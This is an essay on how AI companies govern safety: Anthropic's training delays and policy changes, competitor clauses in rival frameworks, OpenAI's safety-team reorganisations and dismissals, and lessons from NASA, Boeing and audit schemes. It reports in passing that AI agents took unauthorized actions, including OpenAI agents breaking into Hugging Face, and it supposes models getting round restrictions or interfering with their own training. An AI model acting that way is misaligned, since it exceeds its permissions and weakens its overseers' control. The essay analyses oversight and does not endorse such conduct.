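On 30 November, Anthropic announced delays that its policy did not require. It said it had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails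 in new essay*, quotes him as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times. The company, acting alone, adopted about a sixth to a quarter of that delay. The difference roughly shows how much he believes competition limits the company's caution.

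Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway process would need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days if each wait lasted 60 to 90 days. Staff can also keep using the previous model for the same research while they wait.

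Still, Anthropic had said it would do less than this. In June it argued that a pause by a single company would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus to mean that the company would slow development only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic disclosed a delay it had begun alone. Competition evidently leaves room for a delay of several weeks, but this is weak evidence about whether it would allow a pause that could last for years.

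Anthropic has not written the delays into its policy, so it can end them without amending the policy. Version 3.4 was still in force when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Competitors in the other frameworks

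OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their commitments depend on competitors before Anthropic wrote version 3.0. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. A year later Anthropic drew almost the same distinction between what it recommended for the industry and what it would do itself.

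In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

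Counting Anthropic's footnote of October 2024, three leading companies made such exceptions within about six months. They may have copied one another, as they did with other parts of the frameworks, but they probably also felt some pressure from the competitors their exceptions mention.

OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity is the best example of a company declaring that it had crossed a threshold with burdensome requirements. Under the 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Fortune reports that OpenAI brought in monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and automatically pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert within that time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took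 unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking steps such as giving models to selected partners first and slowing some releases.

It is difficult to tell how much OpenAI's framework contributed to its slowdown, because the earlier misalignment incidents would have been a reason to slow down even without a threshold. The case does suggest that a company won't necessarily stay silent when a threshold imposes heavy demands. It also fits Karnofsky's view of achievable goals, because OpenAI could build a monitoring system and limit early access within weeks or months, while nobody could have met ASL-4's security requirements that quickly.

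### Drift, learning or competition

Learning best explains the changes to testing. Anthropic had run tests every three months and found that this schedule left too little time to improve the tests. Its risk reports, which grew out of the ASL-3 report that staff had found useful, added a great deal of work. They have also revealed faults that the old policy had not required the company to publish, such as the long gap in the filters. The extra work and disclosure make it unlikely that Anthropic only wanted to make its next release easier.

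Competition is the better explanation for the loss of the pause commitment, though it was not the only cause. Nobody knew how to build the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to demand. A company without rivals could have paused until somebody found out, but Anthropic had rivals close behind. Its leaders considered a pause of that length unacceptable and saw little prospect of a law that would stop everyone. They changed the policy before the situation they expected had arrived, so the change also depended on their forecast of how others would behave.

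The case for drift rests on smaller revisions. Anthropic excluded insiders in version 2.2 and clarified the AI-research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4. It gave a plausible reason each time, but each change also made the standard easier to meet or the threshold harder to cross. If honest corrections were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would favour Anthropic by chance one time in eight. The pattern is suggestive at most, especially since version 3.3 made changes in both directions.

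A company can also weaken its promises without reducing its effort. Axios reported that in the months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, it moved engineers from products to security and required each team to meet set criteria before going back. If drift means moving hours and money away from the goal, the evidence from 2026 mostly suggests the opposite. That year's incidents probably did more than the Roadmap to cause this shift towards security, and the company could reverse it as easily as it began it.

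The goal has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. It now emphasises the risk from the whole industry. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can best pull others towards safer practices when it leads, but admits that leading also accelerates the field. On that reasoning, almost any release that keeps Anthropic in front can count as helping safety. An observer would struggle to show that the company had missed this goal, whereas a failure to meet the old one would have been fairly easy to show.

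January will be a partial test, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Outsiders would learn much more from that decision if the company published its criteria beforehand.

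## Where the safety team sits and what objecting costs

A promise to hold back a dangerous model has no effect unless somebody inside the company says the model is dangerous and others act on the warning. Whether this happens depends partly on whom the safety staff report to, who sets their pay and how early they hear about a new model.

A company can put its safety staff in a separate department or among the people who build its models. A separate department can object without asking the builders' manager, but it may hear about a problem too late, and the builders may ignore it. Staff who work beside the builders hear about problems early, but their manager may be responsible for releasing the model on time, which makes it harder for them to object.

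Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate department learns of 40% of serious problems before release and gets 90% of those fixed, while a merged team learns of 90% but gets only 40% of those fixed. Each prevents 36% of the problems. The separate department would gain much more from better information than from more power. If it learned of 60% of the problems, it would prevent 54%, but if it got everything it already learns of fixed, it would prevent only 40%. The merged team would gain much more from more power than from better information.

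### What ethics staff say about their work

Most research on this question concerns staff who work on fairness, privacy and similar issues. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Co-workers were usually friendly towards the ethics staff's work, but product managers controlled the time and money. Morgan (a pseudonym), a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

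The companies judged product teams by a few measures, such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that slowing down harmful activity would cost the company less than leaving it alone. He never saw proof that strong. When ethics staff offered engineers a tool for checking fairness, some engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.

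Because ethics staff had little formal authority, they relied on personal relationships, which reorganisations kept breaking. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Staff also took a personal risk when they objected. Dave, who had started one company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a problem appeared near a launch, and he had no protection. Several participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

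Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The sample may therefore leave out the people with the most to fear, and perhaps contented people who saw no reason to take part. The researchers separately sent questions about these teams to ten product managers they knew. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to prove much, but a team that product managers have never heard of is unlikely to influence their products.

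Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. One had belonged to a team with its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. Teams inside product or engineering groups knew more about upcoming work and could plan better, which is the main argument for placing them there.

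Product teams that agreed to work with ethics staff often had a personal interest in the subject. A safety team that works only where people welcome it will probably miss the products that most need checking. Ethics staff made more progress when they could present a concern as one of legal compliance or product quality. Concerns that fit neither description tend to get little attention, so Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics".

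*Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers* (Genevieve Smith and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 interviews and a survey of 300 people in product roles. Many were unsure what acting responsibly meant and assumed other teams were handling it. A separate safety office could encourage that assumption. Some product managers still took small steps that didn't need anyone's permission, such as adding a review within their own team.

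All three studies rely on people's accounts of their own workplaces. None of them measured whether the products became safer or more dangerous.

### How far this applies to catastrophic risk

Catastrophic-risk teams also face launch dates and reorganisations, and they probably find it even harder to prove their case. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff struggled to communicate speculative harms. Unlike a fairness team, which can collect complaints after a launch, a catastrophic-risk team has no past catastrophes to show a product manager.

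Most of the ethics staff had no formal process that could stop a launch. A few of Ali's participants worked at companies where mandatory impact assessments could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval, and these participants usually spoke well of the assessments. Frontier safety frameworks give catastrophic-risk teams a similar process, and they also specify thresholds for engineers who ask for one.

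Safety researchers at the leading AI companies also have more bargaining power than most ethics staff. Jan Leike and John Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic within months of each other in 2024. A researcher who can quickly get a similar job at a rival risks less by objecting, but may still have company shares to lose that are worth more than many years' salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. It dropped those terms after the news site Vox reported on them. The silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

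### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has moved or closed several safety teams since 2024. That May it disbanded Superalignment, a team it had promised a fifth of its computing power, and moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2025), he also said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities.

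In October 2024 OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness, a team that advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote as he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. He also wanted more freedom to publish, so his departure was at most partly a protest.

OpenAI had set up a small Mission Alignment team that September to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. In February 2026 it disbanded the team and reassigned its members, calling this a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left the company in July. Because the team's job was to promote the mission, not to test models or approve releases, closing it is weaker evidence of drift than closing Superalignment.

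The July 2026 change affected people much closer to release decisions. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems. Saachi Jain took over, at first temporarily, and became the third person to hold the job since 2024. Stan notes that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

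The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had "not disbanded" the team, but the two sides agree on much of the arrangement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, including biological risk and cybersecurity, and by OpenAI's account they all report to Jain.

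Constantin argued in the original article that no single team still had a complete view of the risks. That would matter for dangers that span several subjects, such as a model using its hacking ability to interfere with its own training. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain can assemble that view. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how many people still worked on these risks and whether Jain could stop a release without Glaese's agreement than from settling whether the team still existed.

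After merging safety and research, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September, and around the start of October it shelved the launch of a newer version that had failed the company's own safety tests. This is good evidence that a company with this structure can still refuse a launch. But the decision followed some very public incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the same managers might be less careful after a year without such incidents. Caution about releases also did not stop the company from building stronger models. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training one significantly more powerful than Astra.

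### Three dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

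The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the information.

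Achiam, who had left by then, did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a severe step. Without knowing what kind it was, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being candid with an evaluator.

The dismissals could discourage employees from speaking openly even if OpenAI's account is correct. Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what a document leaves out. If those employees don't know which conversation could get them fired, they are safest saying as little as possible. The three researchers feared that this had already begun. OpenAI could reduce the problem without revealing any secrets by telling staff exactly what they may share with METR and who can approve sharing anything else.

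### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who was not one of the three, resigned and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He complained about the pace of work and the level of care, not about confidentiality.

Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He was therefore responsible for much of the paperwork that outsiders use to judge the company. Yet he blamed its culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

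He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought the company could not be careful enough while it "sprints from one launch to the next". He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that the consequences of each error were growing as models became more capable (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

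He describes drift more than deception, since he thinks sincere people followed a process that did not make them careful enough. This is one man's judgement, but he had watched 12 launches from the inside. Sceptics online replied that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would help readers judge what leaving had cost him financially, but not whether the launches were rushed.

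### Departures and people who stay

Other companies have had similar departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. Another Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Two of xAI's co-founders left within 24 hours of each other in February, but the Entrepreneur article does not indicate that safety was the reason.

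Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. It said this would bring their work closer to the products, which is the usual argument for integration. Google's best-known dispute was with Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, who left in December 2020 after a conflict over a research paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. Ali's participants at several companies cited her as a warning about the risk of speaking up, so one dispute can affect people far from the team involved.

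Safety staff who stay get less attention than those who leave. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their team working on the safety of advanced AI had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. This growth is evidence of investment, but a larger team can still lack the power to stop a release. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's jailbreak filters is a better defence of close cooperation, because a separate department could have demanded the filters but could hardly have built them alone.

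Departures are visible, but the people who write public letters about them are not a random sample. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including Schulman, one of its co-founders. Judging whether eight was unusual would require the size of the group and its normal turnover rate. A department of 200 that loses 15% of its staff a year for ordinary reasons would see 30 people leave, and three angry essays could make all 30 look like protesters. Departures can also understate discontent, because unhappy people who need the salary or a visa may stay and say nothing.

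When safety researchers move to a rival, the field keeps their skills, but the company they left loses people who knew its systems and were willing to object. Repeated departures can therefore change a company even if it never intended to weaken its safety work, because those who remain will on average be more comfortable with how things are done.

### How a warning becomes normal

People can grow comfortable in this way even if they never stop caring about safety. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

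Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings were meant to seal the joint, and the design made no allowance for gas damaging them. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They studied the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and kept flying the shuttle. When later flights brought worse damage, they accepted a little more each time, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that they had been right.

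Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People accept a small departure from the original standard for a good reason, and that departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. She argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Critics of Vaughan's account can point out that the danger did not look normal to everybody. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives, but he did not have the authority to stop the launch.

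The safety staff could not help him because nobody had invited them to the discussion. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that, at two NASA centres, safety offices reported to the units they were supposed to check. NASA's safety staff could therefore be ignored, and they also depended on the people they might have had to oppose.

An AI company could normalise a warning in much the same way. The first time a model gets round a restriction in a test, staff investigate for a week and find that it did no harm. By the tenth time, they may record it as known behaviour and move on. They may be right, since some strange behaviour is harmless and Vaughan's case, which ended in disaster, may not be typical. They could judge this better if they had written down, after the first case, what would make them stop. A merged team is more likely to share the builders' sense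 of what is normal, but a separate team that gets all its information from the builders may come to share it too.

### Independent authority at NASA and Boeing

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had come off in more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit but did not get them.

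The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work, found that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The burden of proof was reversed in the same way for James, the intern in Ali's study, who needed proof that harmful activity would cost his company money. If the people who want to launch do not have to show that it is safe, the launch is more likely to go ahead when the evidence is uncertain.

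NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters after the *Challenger* accident, but the board found that it had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff, who depended on the programme for money. The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to take responsibility for the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of the board's models was the US Navy's submarine programme, which separates technical authority similarly.

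The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68% even without reforms ((111/113)²²). The board based its case on a detailed account of what went wrong and did not test its proposal against an alternative.

A company can move staff into an independent position and still leave them exposed, as Boeing did. The Federal Aviation Administration lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, so they may have to refuse something their employer wants. Congress ordered a review of this system after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The expert panel reported in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drawing on seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

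By then Boeing had changed the reporting lines so that these employees answered less to the business units whose work they approved. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. It also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently, and that some employees doubted they could report a problem without suffering for it.

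The panel did not investigate particular accidents, so its report cannot show that retaliation made any aircraft less safe. Its point about pay applies quite directly to AI companies. OpenAI's organisation chart shows that safety staff report to Glaese, but not who decides their bonuses or whether an objection that delayed a launch would count for or against them.

No study has compared how often safety staff catch and stop real dangers when they work separately from the builders and when they work alongside them. NASA and Boeing changed their structures after disasters, while also changing much else, and OpenAI has merged and split its teams too often for anyone to isolate the effect of a single change. There is stronger evidence that safety staff need to hear about problems early and that the manager who wants the launch should not control their pay. A company can arrange both without first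 deciding which department safety staff belong to.

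## Which outside checks have been shown to work

When a company chooses and pays its own outside auditor, the auditor may lose the client for honestly reporting problems, much as an employee can lose a bonus. Economists have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor, in an industry where they could also measure whether the harm itself fell.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

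In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in its air and water. As safeguards, the court limited audit firms to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

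These safeguards did little. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a token review.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the rules for a random half of them in four ways:

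- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so factories could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

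The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of factories audited under the ordinary rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit.

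Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report this falsely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

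More accurate reports also led the Gujarat factories under the new rules to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, it was nearly seven times the legal limit, so a fifth of it is a large amount. This drop in pollution matters more for AI than the gain in honesty, because an AI company could publish more accurate reports without becoming any safer.

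The factories probably cut pollution because they feared the regulator, which could have their electricity cut off. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered a disconnection over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for pollution under one and a half times the limit. Almost all the fall in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

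The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few very dirty factories under the ordinary rules account for part of the difference in pollution, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. For air pollution alone, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers made the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might have learned to collude if the scheme had lasted longer. Even so, random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a case study of a refinery or an AI company.

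### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies graded their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

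In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, using the figures that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and line of business.

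The scheme's members polluted more than other companies in the same lines of business, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that the scheme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could cite real progress even though its scheme had not evidently caused it.

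Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. A company that finds pollution hard to reduce might join to learn from others, which would make the scheme look worse than it is. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, raised this problem and noted that the second of the earlier estimates was imprecise because few plants had changed membership status. Their published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and adjusted for the choice to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average.

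The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using a second method, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 accidents. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

Both results could be right, because a voluntary scheme may help companies do what they already have good reason to do. They have good reason to prevent explosions, which wreck their own equipment and make the news, but less reason to cut routine pollution, which mostly harms the neighbours.

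From 2005 the association required its members to get certified by accredited outside firms. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

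The likely reason is that the standard did not specify how much a company could emit. The auditors certified that the company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, according to a draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). By 2002 the law also covered 75% of the scheme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had less left to improve.

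### The nuclear institute

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute sends experienced operators, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant. It then grades the plant privately, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, says in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the utilities gave the institute "ample authority to bring pressure for change" because the actions of one utility affect them all.

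Each utility also has a financial reason to want the others to run their plants well. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help to pay, through what the NRC calls retrospective premiums. Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the NRC, argues that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

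The institute can also turn to the regulator. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and then ordered a shutdown.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. These figures measure reliability more directly than meltdown risk, although a plant with fewer faults is probably safer too.

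It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some weak plants closed. Jeff Place, speaking for the institute in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities most of the credit and also names a research body, a trade association and an insurer. The whole industry joined, so there is no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem affects most self-regulation in industries with few companies. The institute may well have prevented accidents, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

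### What separates the cases

| Scheme | Who checked | What they checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | Auditors hired by the factory | Pollution, often only on paper | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | Auditors assigned at random | Pollution, with repeat readings | More honest reports and less pollution |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the companies themselves | Progress on management practices | No fall in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
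| Responsible Care from 2005 | Accredited outside firms | Management systems | No detectable change |
| Nuclear institute | Institute staff and operators from other utilities | How well staff ran the plant | Large improvement, cause uncertain |

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders" who are independent enough to be unbiased and knowledgeable enough to judge. King later added, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes tend to have forums where members can agree on new rules. Certification failed in the chemical industry, which suggests that independence is not enough if the outsiders check management systems and nobody sets a limit on the harm.

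Gujarat had a measurable outcome, a regulator that punished bad results, and auditors who did not depend on the factories. Responsible Care also had a measurable outcome, since the government collected emissions data, but the association did not use the data to punish anyone. Shared liability appears only in the nuclear case, so the argument for it rests more on economic reasoning than on evidence.

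### Who chooses, pays and informs AI evaluators

Most AI companies choose their own outside evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did. The main exceptions are government institutes in Britain and the United States, which have tested models since 2024 under voluntary agreements. These institutes are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's common pool because taxpayers fund them, but companies can withdraw from the agreements.

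Anthropic's policy has fairly strict rules on conflicts of interest for the people who review its risk reports. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers and managers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers also should not be teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, though the policy does not specify who should pay them.

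METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to give it access, and an evaluator in that position may worry that a harsh report will lead a company to refuse access next time. Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples at the factory, whereas AI evaluators often work from what a company gives them, as METR did in several of its reviews.

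Under the policy, reviewers of a risk report see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though different reviewers may get different sections. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This gives them much more freedom than an auditor in Gujarat had when the fee depended on a favourable report.

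The Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's separate oversight body, provides a further check. Since a policy change on 29 April 2026, Anthropic has had to arrange an outside review of all or part of a risk report whenever the trust asks, and the trust must approve the reviewers. The trust can also decide on its own that the public version of a report leaves out too much. If that report covers a model past the AI-research threshold, the decision makes a full outside review compulsory.

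Anthropic selects the reviewers and the trust can only accept or reject them, so a reviewer who wants more work still has a reason to please the company. Choosing among qualified reviewers by lottery would give the company much less influence. The review can also be private, so the public might never learn what it found. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, whether or not the trust agrees.

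About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own policy. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it resembles the certification that had no detectable effect in the chemical industry.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it does not require the developer to use any. The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. It allows exceptions, for example when a company has searched early and found nobody qualified. In both cases the company chooses the evaluator.

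Two California bills would have gone further. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits of whether developers followed the law. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. If developers could choose among competing certifiers, they would have the same reason to look for a lenient one as Gujarat's factories did.

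Anthropic says in its own policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must submit a risk analysis and whether their arguments are good enough. Those third parties would be independent, but they would also need effective penalties. A factory cannot operate without electricity, but a company with billions in revenue can easily pay a fine under SB 53, which is capped at $1 million per violation.

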